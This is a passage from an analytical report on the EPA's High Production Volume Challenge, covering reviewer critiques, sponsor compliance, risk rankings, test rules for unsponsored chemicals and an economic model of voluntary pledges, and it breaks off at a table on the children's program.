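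Read-across became more widely used after the Challenge, though slowly. A report by the European Communities (2005) described its use by regulators as "still quite limited" and called for practical guidance. Later OECD guidance on grouping chemicals traces its origins to what EPA wrote for the Challenge in 1998. The basis for grouping has also improved in some cases. An OECD (2019) case study covers solvents related to ethylene glycol methyl ether, which damages the testicles. It groups them by the acids the body turns them into, which gives a biological reason to expect the same harm. The case study demonstrates the method but does not measure how often it is right.

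In 2022 EPA was planning research to update its chemical categories and read-across methods. The Environmental Defense Fund (2022) supported the work and urged EPA to use its legal powers to obtain more test data, which it said could be "extremely valuable" for checking the accuracy of such methods.

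## What reviewers found, and what EPA did with the data

By July 2007, EPA, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), or both had reviewed 404 initial submissions from sponsors. For 336 of these (83%), at least one reviewer commented that more testing or information was or might be needed. The reviewers also disputed the sponsor's case for 59 of 130 proposed categories (45%). EDF compiled these figures from documents that EPA had posted.

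### What the objections were about

The 83% combines two kinds of comment. Sometimes a reviewer thought more testing was clearly needed, usually because an old study was unreliable or the sponsor had given a weak reason for leaving out a result. In other cases the sponsor had described its data too briefly for the reviewer to tell whether more testing was needed, and a fuller summary might have been enough.

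Requests for extra animal tests were less common. According to Bishop and colleagues, EPA had commented on 413 of the 428 test plans submitted by January 2010 and had asked for 154 animal tests that sponsors had not proposed. At most 37% of the plans EPA commented on, then, drew such a request. The remaining objections must have come from EDF alone or concerned something else, such as missing details or tests on water fleas and algae.

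The disputes over categories affected more chemicals, because most sponsored chemicals belonged to a category. A badly drawn category undermined every result that its sponsor had inferred from one member to another.

EDF also gave each submission it reviewed a letter grade. On the usual four-point scale, the average fell from 3.4 in 2001 to 2.4 in 2003, stayed near that level for two years, and dropped to 1.8 in 2006. EPA's early impression supports the high initial grades. After the first 55 test plans, it wrote that sponsors were "doing a good job following the various guidance documents". The low grades at the end have no comparable outside check. In a slide presentation, *Recent U.S. EPA Initiatives on Chemical Testing and Assessment*, Denison (2008) asked whether the cause was test plan "fatigue". Another possible explanation is that the companies that cared least about the program filed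 last.

EDF graded the plans but was also a party to the dispute, and the graders also wrote EDF's comments. They were well qualified, though. George Lucier had directed the toxicology program at the federal environmental health institute, and Hazel Matthews had been a senior chemist in the National Toxicology Program. Animal protection groups, the only other outsiders who commented regularly, would have marked down some of the same plans for proposing too many tests.

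The grades and the 83% also apply only to first drafts. EDF acknowledged that sponsors appeared to have dealt with many of the criticisms in their revisions, and that it had no systematic way to judge the final data.

### What sponsors did with the criticism

Sponsors had no legal duty to follow a reviewer's advice, or even to answer it. They had revised 330 plans by January 2010, which left at least 83 of the plans that EPA commented on unchanged. Some of those may not have needed revision.

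Bishop and colleagues compared EPA's comments on animal tests with what sponsors then did. EPA asked sponsors to add some tests and drop others, and sponsors were much more willing to drop tests than to add them.

| EPA's request | Tests | Sponsors complied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a proposed test as unnecessary | 49 | 37 | 76% |
| Replace it with a test using fewer or no animals | 62 | 41 | 66% |
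| Run an additional test | 154 | 75 | 49% |
| All requests | 265 | 153 | 58% |

The 75 additional tests may be an overestimate, since Bishop and colleagues assumed that sponsors who had not replied would do as EPA asked.

The figures only partly support cost as the explanation for the 79 refusals. Sponsors agreed to 29 of the 58 extra fish tests that EPA wanted and 44 of the 90 combined tests for reproductive or developmental harm. The combined tests are far more expensive, so sponsors should have refused a larger share of them if cost were the main reason. Sponsors also paid for 12 tests that EPA had told them were unnecessary, and added another 43 after EPA's review for reasons that may have been unrelated to the program.

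Refusing a recommended test did not always leave a gap in the data. For the ionone derivatives, a group of flavor and fragrance chemicals, EPA recommended a new developmental study that would have used more than 1,000 animals. The sponsor instead sent a more thorough analysis of a 1986 hamster study it had already cited. That may have been a reasonable answer, since, according to the sponsor, people get more of these chemicals from fruit and vegetables than from flavored products. But the sponsor itself decided that the answer was reasonable, and if EPA had disagreed, it could have ordered the test only by making the findings required for a test rule.

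EPA rejected 33 of sponsors' 74 claims that a chemical needed fewer tests because it stayed inside sealed equipment, and 34 of their 76 arguments that the evidence as a whole made a particular test unnecessary. Bishop and colleagues complain that EPA often gave no specific reason for rejecting the sealed-equipment claims, which would have made it harder for a sponsor to fix the problem.

EPA also fell further and further behind in its comments. In the early years it reviewed nearly every submission within about 120 days, but by July 2007 some of its comments were more than a year overdue. A sponsor could start testing after the 120 days, but without EPA's comments it risked running a test that EPA would later call inadequate or unnecessary.

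### Sorting 755 chemicals by computer

The Challenge did not require anyone to check the final data. EPA took on that job in November 2005, when it accepted a plan from an advisory committee whose members included industry and EDF. EPA agreed to judge whether each chemical's data were complete and sound, decide how hazardous the chemical was, and publish the result. It was to finish the high-priority chemicals within two years and the rest by the end of 2009.

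EPA first sorted the chemicals by computer. The program compared each chemical's results on key endpoints with fixed thresholds, taken mostly from the international system for classifying and labeling hazardous chemicals. It then assigned the chemical to a priority group based on how many thresholds it crossed and by how much. By December 2006 EPA had sorted 755 chemicals.

| Result | Chemicals | Share |
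|---|---|---|
| First priority | 213 | 28% |
| Second priority | 118 | 16% |
| First or second priority | 10 | 1% |
| Third priority | 142 | 19% |
| Could not be assigned | 272 | 36% |

The largest group was made up of chemicals the computer could not place because their data were incomplete or ambiguous. EPA staff would have to examine those by hand. Of the 483 chemicals the computer did place, 44% went into the first group.

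EDF took the size of the first group as a sign that many HPV chemicals would prove hazardous enough to need further assessment or control. That is plausible, but the sort was only a way to decide which chemicals to review first. It used sponsors' data without verification, and many chemicals did not yet have full data sets. The database behind it often held several studies of one chemical for the same endpoint without identifying the best one, and the studies reported results in different units.

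### Gaps in data that sponsors called final

In the second stage, EPA scientists reviewed submissions and wrote documents called hazard characterizations. According to EPA's *About HPV Chemical Hazard Characterizations*, each one summarized the submitted data, evaluated their quality and completeness, and gave EPA's own judgment of the hazards. EPA also searched public sources for relevant studies the sponsor had left out. It circulated five drafts between December 2006 and June 2007, and found gaps in at least two of the five "final" submissions. It began publishing the documents regularly in September 2007.

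EDF later reported that EPA had found gaps in about 30% of the final submissions it reviewed. The figure comes from *Environmental Defense Fund's Comments on ChAMP* (Denison, 2008), which attributes it to "EPA's own accounting". According to a footnote, however, EDF calculated the percentage itself by reading each hazard characterization and counting those in which EPA had identified at least one gap (27 of 89). EDF believed that at least several more submissions had gaps that EPA had missed.

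The 30% figure may not hold for the whole program. It is a share of documents rather than chemicals, and the 89 documents covered about 250 chemicals because many dealt with whole categories. EPA also generally reviewed its first-priority chemicals first, so the 89 were not a random sample.

Still, the figure gives a rough idea of how far the count of completed pledges might fall. Of the 959 data sets that EDF counted as final in 2007, OECD governments had reviewed 255, and only the sponsors had judged the other 704 complete. If 30% of the 704 had gaps, about 745 complete data sets would remain, or 39% of the chemicals that companies had sponsored from the original list. This estimate counts a data set as incomplete if even one endpoint is missing, which is strict but follows the terms of the pledge.

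Of the chemicals EPA had characterized by May 2008, it rated about a quarter as a high hazard to human health, half as moderate and a quarter as low. For these chemicals, the program had produced what EDF and EPA originally wanted, which was for government scientists to judge publicly how toxic widely used chemicals were. But EPA was publishing these judgments too slowly. It had promised to cover some 1,200 chemicals by the end of 2009, and in a May 2009 blog post Denison counted about 130 characterizations covering 315.

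EPA did most of that work in the first eight months. It covered about 250 chemicals between September 2007 and May 2008, but only about 65 more in the following year. By then it had moved on to ranking chemicals by risk.

### Ranking chemicals by risk

In August 2007, at a summit in Montebello, Canada, the United States promised Canada and Mexico that it would assess thousands of existing chemicals by 2012. EPA set up the Chemical Assessment and Management Program (ChAMP) to do this. The commitment covered chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least 25,000 pounds a year. EPA put their number at about 6,750, including about 2,750 HPV chemicals.

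EPA planned to give each HPV chemical a high, medium or low priority for further action by combining hazard data from the Challenge or the OECD program with exposure data from its 2006 survey of manufacturers. It would rank chemicals made in smaller amounts mainly by hazard, since it had little information on how people used them.

The exposure data were weaker than the hazard data. The Challenge had not required any, and the 2006 survey covered only one year of production. The survey asked manufacturers how their customers used a chemical, but they had to answer only if the information was "readily obtainable". Denison's April 2009 post, *ChAMP*, cites EPA's summary of the responses. Manufacturers said they could not readily obtain the answer about 20% of the time when asked which consumer or commercial products contained their chemical, and about 40% of the time when asked about products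 intended for children. They also claimed about a third of the processing and use data as confidential, so EPA could see it but the public could not.

By that April, EPA had ranked 212 chemicals by risk: 6 high, 56 medium and 150 low. It had ranked eight more as high priority because their sponsors never delivered the hazard data they had promised. This was a sensible response to a broken pledge because it made missing data count against the chemical.

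EDF objected to how EPA had reached some of the low rankings. Three of its examples come from the first eight sets of rankings, in 2008:

- **Butyric acid:** EPA had data showing its use in food, varnish, cosmetics and detergents. It still ranked the risk to consumers and children as low, because manufacturers had reported that all of their production went into making other chemicals.
- **Dimethyl succinate:** EPA ranked children's exposure as low, although it cited a source that listed food additives as a major use.
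- **Dicarboxylic acids:** Some members of this category caused moderate to severe eye irritation. EPA ranked the risk to workers as low on the assumption that employers followed standard hygiene practices, although the manufacturer had not supplied the information on worker exposure.

EDF, an opponent, selected these three doubtful cases, and they do not show how many of the 150 low rankings were wrong. But Denison reports that EPA's advisory committee on children's health had raised very similar points in a 2008 letter to the agency's head.

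### Could EPA call a chemical low priority without full data?

Charles Auer, EPA's former toxics director, defended the program in his replies to Denison's May post. To justify screening chemicals on incomplete data, he argued that the OECD itself now focused less on "data gaps" and more on "data needs". The exposure survey had limits, but he considered it the most current and comprehensive information of its kind that any government had. The rankings were only relative, and EPA could revise them as new data came in, for example from the tests required by REACH, the European Union's new chemicals law.

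Denison accepted that partial data could justify a high ranking, since one test showing toxicity is enough for a chemical to deserve attention, but he objected to using partial data to justify a low ranking. EPA's documents on low-priority chemicals stated that there would be no follow-up for the time being, so nobody would have a reason to produce data that might change the ranking. Further study would reveal the mistake if EPA wrongly ranked a safe chemical as high priority, but a dangerous chemical wrongly ranked as low priority would probably go unnoticed.

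EDF counted dozens of chemicals that EPA had given low priority despite significant gaps in their basic hazard data. Denison also answered the point about Europe in *ChAMP's double standard*, saying that companies registering a chemical there in 2010 would only have to propose any new animal tests, so the results would arrive later.

Denison had the stronger argument, mainly because of what EPA did after ranking a chemical. Provisional low rankings would have done little harm if EPA had ordered companies to fill the gaps, but it had not started to do so. Its response to high rankings was almost as weak. In 2008 it gave high priority to three chemicals, the solvents monoglyme and diglyme and the flame retardant hexabromocyclododecane, but then only encouraged their makers to send in whatever information they had.

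Auer had a stronger case about where the focus on risk came from. Denison had written that EPA chose it entirely on its own, and the Montebello agreement says only that the United States would "assess" chemicals. But Auer quoted an EPA press release from the day of the summit that promised "risk characterizations", so EPA had publicly understood its commitment that way from the start. This explains why EPA changed course, but it does not resolve the problems with the exposure data.

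The change also left EPA's staff less time for hazard characterizations, which anyone could use, no matter how they used the chemical. The public probably lost less than the drop in output after May 2008 suggests, because each risk ranking included an updated review of the chemical's hazards.

### How the program ended

Lisa Jackson became EPA administrator in January 2009 and made stronger management of chemicals one of her priorities. By June 19, EPA had stopped producing risk rankings. Denison (2009) welcomed the decision and asked EPA to return to hazard characterizations.

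Industry groups protested, according to Chemistry World's *Industry groups urge Obama administration to continue progress made under EPA's ChAMP regulations*. The Society of Chemical Manufacturers and Affiliates said some members were still working with EPA on exposure data and did not know whether to continue. Charles Drevna of the National Petrochemical & Refiners Association suspected that the decision was "less about science and more about politics". EPA had then said little publicly about its reasons, but a spokesman told Environmental Protection that the agency was evaluating its whole program on existing chemicals.

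On September 29, 2009, Jackson announced a new approach, and EPA posted a notice that ChAMP had been "superseded". The new approach answered most of EDF's complaints, as Denison (2009) describes in *ChAMP "superseded"*. EPA published hazard characterizations for 100 more HPV chemicals that September, nearly a third as many as it had covered in the previous two years. It also planned to regulate some well-known hazards directly, starting with a list that included bisphenol A and phthalates, both used in plastics.

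EPA now admitted openly that some pledges had failed. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell summarized EPA's plan to issue test rules for chemicals that had no sponsor or whose sponsors had not delivered everything they had promised. In slides from that December, more than ten years after inviting companies to volunteer, EPA (2009) wrote that it intended to "require" companies to fill the remaining gaps.

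The Challenge data seem to have had little influence on which chemicals EPA chose to regulate. By 2012 the agency had written action plans for ten chemicals or groups. Bishop and colleagues identified only two of these as high-volume, bisphenol A and the nonylphenols, and found no sign that the Challenge had brought either to EPA's attention.

### Where the data are now

In 2012 the submissions were still on EPA's website, as the original documents and in the searchable database. EPA had done little to encourage people to use them beyond holding one national conference for users in 2006 and two regional workshops in 2007. It has since stopped updating *Public Use of HPV Chemical Data*, a page that offered the data to the public, other agencies and universities.

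Since Congress amended TSCA in 2016, EPA has been conducting formal risk evaluations to determine whether chemicals present an unreasonable risk. It is unclear how much these evaluations rely on data from the Challenge. EPA's *Draft Systematic Review Protocol Supporting TSCA Risk Evaluations for Chemical Substances* (2021) calls for a new search of the scientific literature for each chemical, then another to fill gaps. Studies that sponsors released could reach an evaluation if they were later published or if a company sent them in.

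The format of the Challenge data limits their value for this purpose. EPA told GAO that it needs full study reports to judge whether a toxicity study is reliable and relevant, but most Challenge sponsors had to supply only summaries. One of the first ten chemicals EPA evaluated, Pigment Violet 29, had toxicity studies that belonged to companies overseas. EPA could not get the full reports from the European Chemicals Agency, so the American manufacturer had to arrange for the owners to provide them. EPA told GAO that information on the other nine was readily available. GAO does not mention the Challenge as a source for any of the ten.

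## What happened to the chemicals nobody sponsored

EPA told companies in 1999 that it would order tests on the eligible chemicals that nobody sponsored. By July 2007 it had ordered tests on 16 of the 265 orphan chemicals, or 6%. Two more rules in 2011 raised the total to about 45.

### Why there were fewer orphans by 2007

Denison counted 532 unsponsored chemicals in January 2004, leaving out those that EPA had exempted or OECD governments had taken on. By July 2007 the number had halved, even though sponsorship had fallen slightly, based on a comparison of his figures with the 2007 count by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF).

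| Chemicals on the original list | January 2004 | July 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempted or removed by EPA | 154 | 425 | +271 |
| Handled by OECD governments | 180 | 193 | +13 |
| Sponsored by companies | 1,916 | 1,899 | −17 |
| Left without a sponsor | 532 | 265 | −267 |

Nearly all of the change came from lower production figures. EPA generally removed a chemical after companies reported a combined total of less than a million pounds in each of two consecutive reporting rounds. It had removed 65 chemicals for this reason by early 2004 and 327 by 2007. Denison had expected this because the figures for the 2002 round had just come out. He judged that 266 of the 532 had probably dropped below a million pounds, 156 were probably true orphans, and 103 had an unclear status. The other seven seemed about to gain sponsors.

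If the production figures were right, 265 is a fairer measure than 532 of what industry had left undone. But the drop is not evidence that the threat of a test rule was working.

### The reasons companies gave

In February 2004 EDF wrote to the chief executives of 202 companies that had reported making or importing unsponsored chemicals, and asked why they had not sponsored them. It received 110 replies. Some companies made several of the chemicals and some chemicals had several makers, so EDF analyzed the replies as 249 company-chemical pairs. These were the most common reasons (a reply could give more than one).

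| Reason | Share of replies | Did EDF accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| We don't make or import it, or will soon stop | 26% | Nearly always |
| We are a minor producer, or one of several | 20% | No |
| It is safe or needs no testing | 17% | No |
| We would work with others or accept a test rule | 15% | No |
| It is exempt from the program | 13% | Sometimes |
| Another sponsored chemical or category covers it, or could | 12% | Sometimes |
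| Total production is, or may be, below a million pounds | 9% | Seldom |

EDF found the reasons sufficient in 29% of the pairings and insufficient in 53%. It generally accepted the companies' factual claims without checking them and judged only whether they justified not sponsoring a chemical.

EDF may have been too hard on companies that wanted to share the cost. For 29 chemicals, companies said they had tried to form a consortium, were still trying, or would be willing to. For 11, they said a test rule was appropriate or necessary to spread the burden. EDF answered that the public's right to know outweighed a company's business interests. But a test rule would have helped these companies, because a manufacturer that runs tests under a rule can claim reimbursement from the others. A company that volunteered alone had to persuade its competitors to contribute or pay for all the testing itself.

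Makers of coal and coke-oven products accounted for a large share of the orphans. Koppers Industries had 13 and United States Steel had 10, and neither company replied. BASF and Dow had eight each and gave reasons that EDF rejected, though BASF had been fairly punctual with the pledges it did make.

### Four proposals and three rules

EPA proposed four groups of chemicals for testing and adopted rules for three of them.

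| Group | Proposed | Chemicals proposed for testing | Adopted | Chemicals in the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2000 | 37 | March 2006 | 17, later 16 |
| Second | July 2008 | 19 | January 2011 | 19 |
| Third | February 2010 | 29 | October 2011 | 15 |
| Fourth | October 2011 | 23, plus 22 for notification only | Testing not adopted by November 2018 | None |

EPA took more than five years to finish the first rule and dropped 20 of its 37 chemicals along the way. EPA said companies had recently sponsored some of them and newer figures showed lower production of others. The threat of required testing worked on the late sponsors, since the proposed rule alone was enough to bring them in. EPA later withdrew the testing requirements for one of the 17 chemicals left in the final rule, a light oil from coke ovens.

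EPA then sought the evidence it would need for more rules. In August 2006 it ordered the makers of 243 unsponsored chemicals to report their production, exposure and unpublished studies, and later excused 35 of the chemicals. This was the two-step approach that industry had recommended to GAO and that EPA officials had called slow. The reports were due that November, but EPA did not propose its second rule until July 2008.

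EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Second Group of Chemicals* (2011) confirms that the second rule kept all 19 of its chemicals. Five of the 19 had also been in the first rule, so the three rules covered 45 different chemicals after the withdrawal. If all 45 were among EDF's 265 orphans, EPA had ordered tests on 17% of the orphans by the end of 2011.

### Why the third rule lost half its chemicals

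EPA explained each loss in the third rule, EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals* (2011).

| Why EPA left the chemical out | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| No basis to find that companies made or imported a million pounds a year | 6 |
| No basis to find substantial human exposure or release | 6 |
| Existing studies were good enough | 1 |
| Unclear which production figures belonged to it | 1 |

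(EPA's lists of named chemicals give six for each of the first two reasons. Elsewhere in the same notice it attributes 11 of those 12 losses to low production.)

The exposure requirement could exclude a chemical no matter how much of it companies made. EPA generally counted exposure as substantial if it reached 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the general public. A product that a few plants sold to a few other plants might meet none of these thresholds. Six of the 14 lost chemicals came from coal or coal tar, the sector where many companies had stayed out of the Challenge and ignored EDF's letters. Five of those six had too little exposure or release to meet the requirements. They may well have posed little risk for that reason, but their makers had avoided both the pledge and the order.

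Even for the 15 chemicals that remained, some of the exposure evidence was thin. For four of them, EPA's figures on exposed workers came from a federal survey that ended in 1983. The survey estimated, for example, that 41,153 workers might come into contact with methyl esters of lard oil. EPA reasoned that because production had not fallen since 1986, worker exposure had probably not fallen either.

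Public comments also prevented some unnecessary testing. Only the solvent 3-pentanone had good enough studies, some of which PETA supplied. Nease Corporation sent EPA data on chemicals similar to dimethylbenzenesulfonic acid. EPA accepted the data in place of every toxicity test and ordered only three measurements of physical properties.

Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Issues Proposed and Final HPV Test Rules* (2011) attributes the losses to changes in production and use between the proposed and final rules. This is part of the explanation, but the length of the delay did not determine how many chemicals were lost. The second rule took about 29 months and lost no chemicals, while the third took 20 months and lost almost half.

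### Did companies run the tests that EPA ordered?

Companies mostly did the required tests, though some took a long time. EPA's *Sunset dates of chemicals subject to final TSCA section 4*, a table last modified in November 2018, gives the status of each testing requirement. For 36 of the 45 chemicals, it lists a past or future expiry date for the requirement, which suggests that companies had finished the tests. Testing was still going on for three chemicals, two of them from the third rule, which had set a deadline of December 2012.

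The other six, including the group of lard oil esters, had no test sponsor, meaning that no company had taken on the work even under a legal order. EPA's procedure was to ask the main manufacturers first, then minor ones, then companies that process the chemical. If all of them declined, every company subject to the rule would be in violation. EPA's table includes no explanation of why this procedure had not produced sponsors. The remaining manufacturers may have left the market, and the rule applied only to companies that made or processed the chemical, or intended to, after the rule took effect.

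### The fourth proposal

In October 2011 EPA tried to stop chemicals from escaping altogether. It proposed two linked rules for 45 chemicals that had never had a sponsor or had lost one. Companies would have to test 23 of them. For the other 22 EPA could not show enough exposure to require testing, so it proposed a significant new use rule, which obliges a company to notify EPA before it starts using a chemical in a specified new way. Two kinds of use would trigger the duty:

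- any use in a consumer product
- any use reasonably likely to expose at least 1,000 workers at a single company

The triggers matched the exposure thresholds for a test rule, so EPA would hear in advance if exposure to one of the 22 was about to become substantial, and could review the chemical. If comments showed that one of the 23 had too little exposure to require testing, EPA could move it to the notification rule without a new round of public comment. Moving a chemical the other way would take longer. Bergeson & Campbell thought EPA would have to propose a new test rule, because it had not yet made all the required findings for those 22.

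Chemicals that had dropped out of the first and third rules had no such safeguard. Denison and Tracy pointed out that companies could expand production or use of these chemicals without EPA learning of it in time. EDF and 15 other groups supported the paired rules and asked EPA to cover these chemicals too.

EPA had said that the fourth group would complete its work on the orphans. But none of the 23 chemicals appears in its November 2018 table, so seven years after the proposal it had still not ordered the tests. (The table covers only testing requirements and doesn't show whether EPA adopted the notification rule.)

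The proposals also left out many orphans. They covered 104 chemicals: 45 in the final rules, 14 that EPA dropped from the third rule, and 45 in the fourth. EPA proposed neither testing nor notification after 2007 for the other 160 or so of the 265 orphans. Many of these had probably fallen below a million pounds a year by then, but EPA's notices do not account for each one.

### A model of the threat

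*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models this kind of bargain, in which a regulator and a polluter negotiate a voluntary agreement while both know that legislation may follow if they fail. In the model with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but the amount of cleanup in it depends on how likely the legislation is.

A voluntary agreement can achieve the same result as a law for less money, because the firm chooses its own methods and both sides save on administration. Both can therefore gain from an agreement, but the firm will not accept one that costs more than it expects to lose by refusing. If legislation is unlikely, that expected loss is small, and the firm will agree to do only a little.

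The same reasoning can be applied to a company deciding whether to carry out an HPV pledge. In a simple version, the company keeps the pledge if:

v ≤ p × m + r

- **v** is the cost of keeping the pledge.
- **p** is the chance that EPA will otherwise compel the company to test.
- **m** is the cost of testing if EPA does compel it.
- **r** is the value of the good reputation that comes from keeping the pledge, or of the bad publicity it avoids.

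The value of m comes from EPA's third rule, which the agency estimated would cost $5.13 million for 15 chemicals, or about $342,000 each. For v, the table uses both $250,000, EPA's estimate for a chemical with no existing data, and an assumed $50,000, because many sponsors had studies on file or could use read-across. For each, it gives the smallest r that would make the pledge worth keeping.

| Chance of an order (p) | Expected cost of an order (p × m) | r needed if v is $250,000 | r needed if v is $50,000 |
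|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $342,000 | None | None |
| 50% | $171,000 | $79,000 | None |
| 6% | $21,000 | $229,000 | $29,000 |

The 6% figure is only an illustration, based on the share of orphans under a test rule in July 2007. Companies that signed up in 1999 may have expected a much higher chance of a test rule, given EPA's warnings that year. If they put the chance above 73%, that threat alone would have justified spending $250,000.

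The 6% may not be the true value of p for other reasons too. It leaves out the companies that volunteered after seeing their chemicals in the first proposal, which the threat of an order was enough to persuade. It also averages over very different chemicals. A company whose product reached thousands of workers had more reason to expect an order than one that sold to a few factories. Orphans are also a biased sample, because companies were most likely to leave a chemical without a sponsor when they thought an order unlikely. Using the 17% that EPA had reached by the end of 2011 would raise the expected cost of an order to about $58,000.

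Delay weakens the threat even when the order is certain. Data under the first rule were due in May 2007, more than seven years after sign-up closed. At the 7% discount rate EPA used in its cost analysis, a bill of $342,000 seven years away equals about $213,000 now. A company facing an immediate bill of $250,000 would do better to wait for the order.

### When several companies make the same chemical

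Segerson and Miceli also considered cases with several firms, where each may hope the others will do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, examined this problem when the threat is against a whole industry. EPA's threat applied to each chemical separately, so a company could not protect its own unsponsored chemical by relying on sponsors of other chemicals.

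The problem remained among the makers of a single chemical. Suppose four companies make equal amounts of it and would split the cost of an order equally. Each would pay about $86,000, but a company that volunteered alone could pay up to $250,000. Even if an order were certain, volunteering would not be worthwhile unless r was at least $164,000. This fits what the minor producers told EDF, and it explains why a company might honestly prefer a test rule to a voluntary program.

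### Why a company might sign and not deliver

Promising safety data and delivering it were separate decisions, and delivering it cost far more. A commitment letter probably cost a company almost nothing and kept its chemical out of the proposed test rule, so it was worth sending even if there was only a small chance that EPA would order testing.

The company faced the expensive decision later, when it had to gather studies or pay for tests. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, treats enforcement as a separate problem because voluntary agreements are generally not legally binding. In the HPV Challenge, both p and r were probably lower by the time delivery was due. In July 2007 EPA still had 249 orphans to deal with, so a late sponsor had little reason to expect an order soon. A company also got the same credit in EPA's headline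 total for a sponsored chemical whether or not it had finished the work. EDF named late sponsors, but few others were keeping track.

A company could therefore break its pledge without having planned to. Suppose the work would cost $100,000. If the company put the chance of an order at 50% in 1999, avoiding that risk was worth $171,000, so it intended to do the work. If it had lowered its estimate to 6% by 2005, avoiding the risk was worth $21,000, and it would finish only if protecting its reputation was worth at least another $79,000.

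This would produce the pattern EDF found in 2007, when companies had sponsored 88% of the eligible chemicals but submitted final data for only 51% of those. The pattern doesn't prove the model right, because EPA's late comments and the slow international route also delayed final data. The model also has to explain why companies submitted final data for about half of the chemicals they sponsored. Because the threat was so weak, those companies must have had low costs, often because they already held the studies, or have cared about their reputation or the data for other reasons.

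Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars think voluntary programs work best when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat. By that reasoning, the threat also has to last until the work is done. EPA could have kept each sponsored chemical in its proposed rule until the data arrived. It came close to this when it set stricter terms for companies that volunteered after it had proposed a rule. Nobody seems to have checked whether those companies finished more often than earlier volunteers.

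## How the program compares with no pledge, an industry-only pledge and a legal duty

The HPV Challenge completed about half of its pledges, a result that is hard to judge without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Companies might have published almost nothing, or a law might have made them publish nearly everything. Nobody tried these alternatives on the same chemicals, but four other cases are useful comparisons: newer chemicals outside the program, a pledge that industry ran by itself, another voluntary EPA program, and the European Union's chemicals law. Each differs from the HPV Challenge in several ways, so none isolates the effect of making participation voluntary.

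### What companies published without a pledge

EPA based the program's list on 1990 production reports. By 2002, more than 700 other chemicals had passed a million pounds a year, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). EPA later searched for public hazard data on 521 of them, using the same six groups of endpoints as in its 1998 study.

| Chemicals | Number | No public hazard data | Full set |
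|---|---|---|---|
| On the 1990 list, searched in 1998 | 2,863 | 43% | 7% |
| High-volume in 1998 and 2002, but not in 1990 | 235 | 49% | 2% |
| High-volume in 2002, but not earlier | 286 | 58% | No figure |

Two percent of 235 is about five chemicals. The newer chemicals had even less public data than the old ones, although online databases had improved greatly. EPA had expected that "the testing of new HPV chemicals will become routine", but by 2007 there was little sign of this.

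These are different chemicals, though, and they had been big sellers for less time, so their makers had earned less from them to pay for tests. EPA also drew the 521 from a list that left out chemicals that companies had already sponsored elsewhere or that the program had exempted. That could exaggerate the gap, but probably not by enough to matter. Even if all of the roughly 130 omitted chemicals had some public data, 281 of about 650 (43%) would still have had none, the same share as in 1998.

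EPA encouraged the makers of these chemicals to join the Challenge, but Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004) reports that they had sponsored only about 100 of the 700. GAO found the same reluctance with chemicals that had not yet reached the market. Companies generally did not test them before sending them to EPA for review, so the agency had to estimate their toxicity from similar chemicals.

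So the makers of the original 2,800 chemicals probably wouldn't have released much data if nobody had asked, but that doesn't show that a voluntary pledge was the best way to ask for it.

### Was it faster than ordering tests?

Even EDF credited the Challenge with producing basic hazard data on more chemicals, in much less time, than any earlier effort. In the program's first nine years or so, sponsors completed 959 data sets for chemicals on the original list, or about 110 a year. EPA's testing orders and enforceable agreements had covered about 200 chemicals in 30 years, or fewer than seven a year. Even if only about 745 of the data sets were complete, as EPA's later reviews suggest, the Challenge was still more than ten times as fast.

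The best argument for the program is that people who wanted to know whether a common solvent harmed fetuses were much more likely to find out through the Challenge than through a test ordered by EPA. That argument holds despite the doubts about data quality.

But the two figures measure different work. A test rule generally produced new experiments, while sponsors filled more than 90% of their endpoints with old studies or estimates. A fairer comparison for that part of the program would be an order to hand over existing studies, which EPA could issue without first showing that a chemical might be dangerous. EPA used this power in 2006 for 208 of the unsponsored chemicals. EDF reports that by early December, soon after the deadline, EPA had received and processed 50 submissions of health and safety studies.

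That was a quick response, though the count does not include the time EPA spent writing the rules. EPA received only 50 submissions for 208 chemicals, but some companies may have had nothing to send. Such an order would also not have obtained read-across or new tests. It might have brought in many of the unpublished studies that sponsors released, but EPA never tried it on the whole list.

The speed also can't be credited entirely to goodwill, since EPA had told companies that it would order tests on whatever they left unsponsored.

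### A pledge run by industry alone

In 2005 the American Chemistry Council (ACC) and other trade associations announced the Extended HPV Program, without EPA as a partner, to deal with the newer chemicals. The ACC, EPA and EDF had identified 574 of these that no existing program covered. Companies were to sign up by December 2005 and supply hazard data for EPA to post between 2006 and 2010.

By July 2007, companies had sponsored 231 of the 574 chemicals, or 40%. A year after its sign-up closed, the HPV Challenge had sponsors for the equivalent of about 77% of its list.

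Part of the difference comes from how the two lists were made. The 574 chemicals were those left after companies had picked the newer chemicals they were willing to sponsor under the older program. Adding back the roughly 100 chemicals they had already sponsored raises the rate to about 49%, which is still far below 77%.

Sign-up may have been low because the industry program had no government partner. EPA had backed the Challenge with a threat, and the industry program apparently came with no similar warning. Companies had also had time to see how weak the original threat was, because by December 2005 EPA had not adopted a single test rule for the orphan chemicals. Some firms may have been tired of preparing data sets. The low sign-up fits all of these explanations, and one program is not enough to separate them.

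The Extended program had made no data public by July 2007, but it was then less than two years into a five-year schedule, too early to judge what sponsors eventually did. No one seems to have published a later count. That is itself a weakness, because EDF at least tracked the original program chemical by chemical.

### The children's program

EPA also ran a second voluntary program, and here an official evaluation exists. The Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program began in December 2000 as a pilot with 23 chemicals, all of them high-volume. It asked for more than the HPV Challenge did. Sponsors had to assess exposure and risk to children as well as hazard, and EPA could ask for up to three tiers of increasingly detailed information:

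1. The sponsor submitted toxicity and exposure data, described the risk to children, and said what further data the next tier would need.
2. A panel of outside experts reviewed the submission.
3. EPA decided whether it needed more data. If it did, the sponsor chose whether to commit to the next tier.

By June 2001, 35 companies and 10 consortia had sponsored 20 of the 23 chemicals, or 87%, almost the same rate as EDF found for eligible chemicals in the HPV Challenge. Ten years later, the EPA Office of Inspector General reviewed the outcomes of all 23.

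| Outcome by 2011 | Chemicals |
|---|---|
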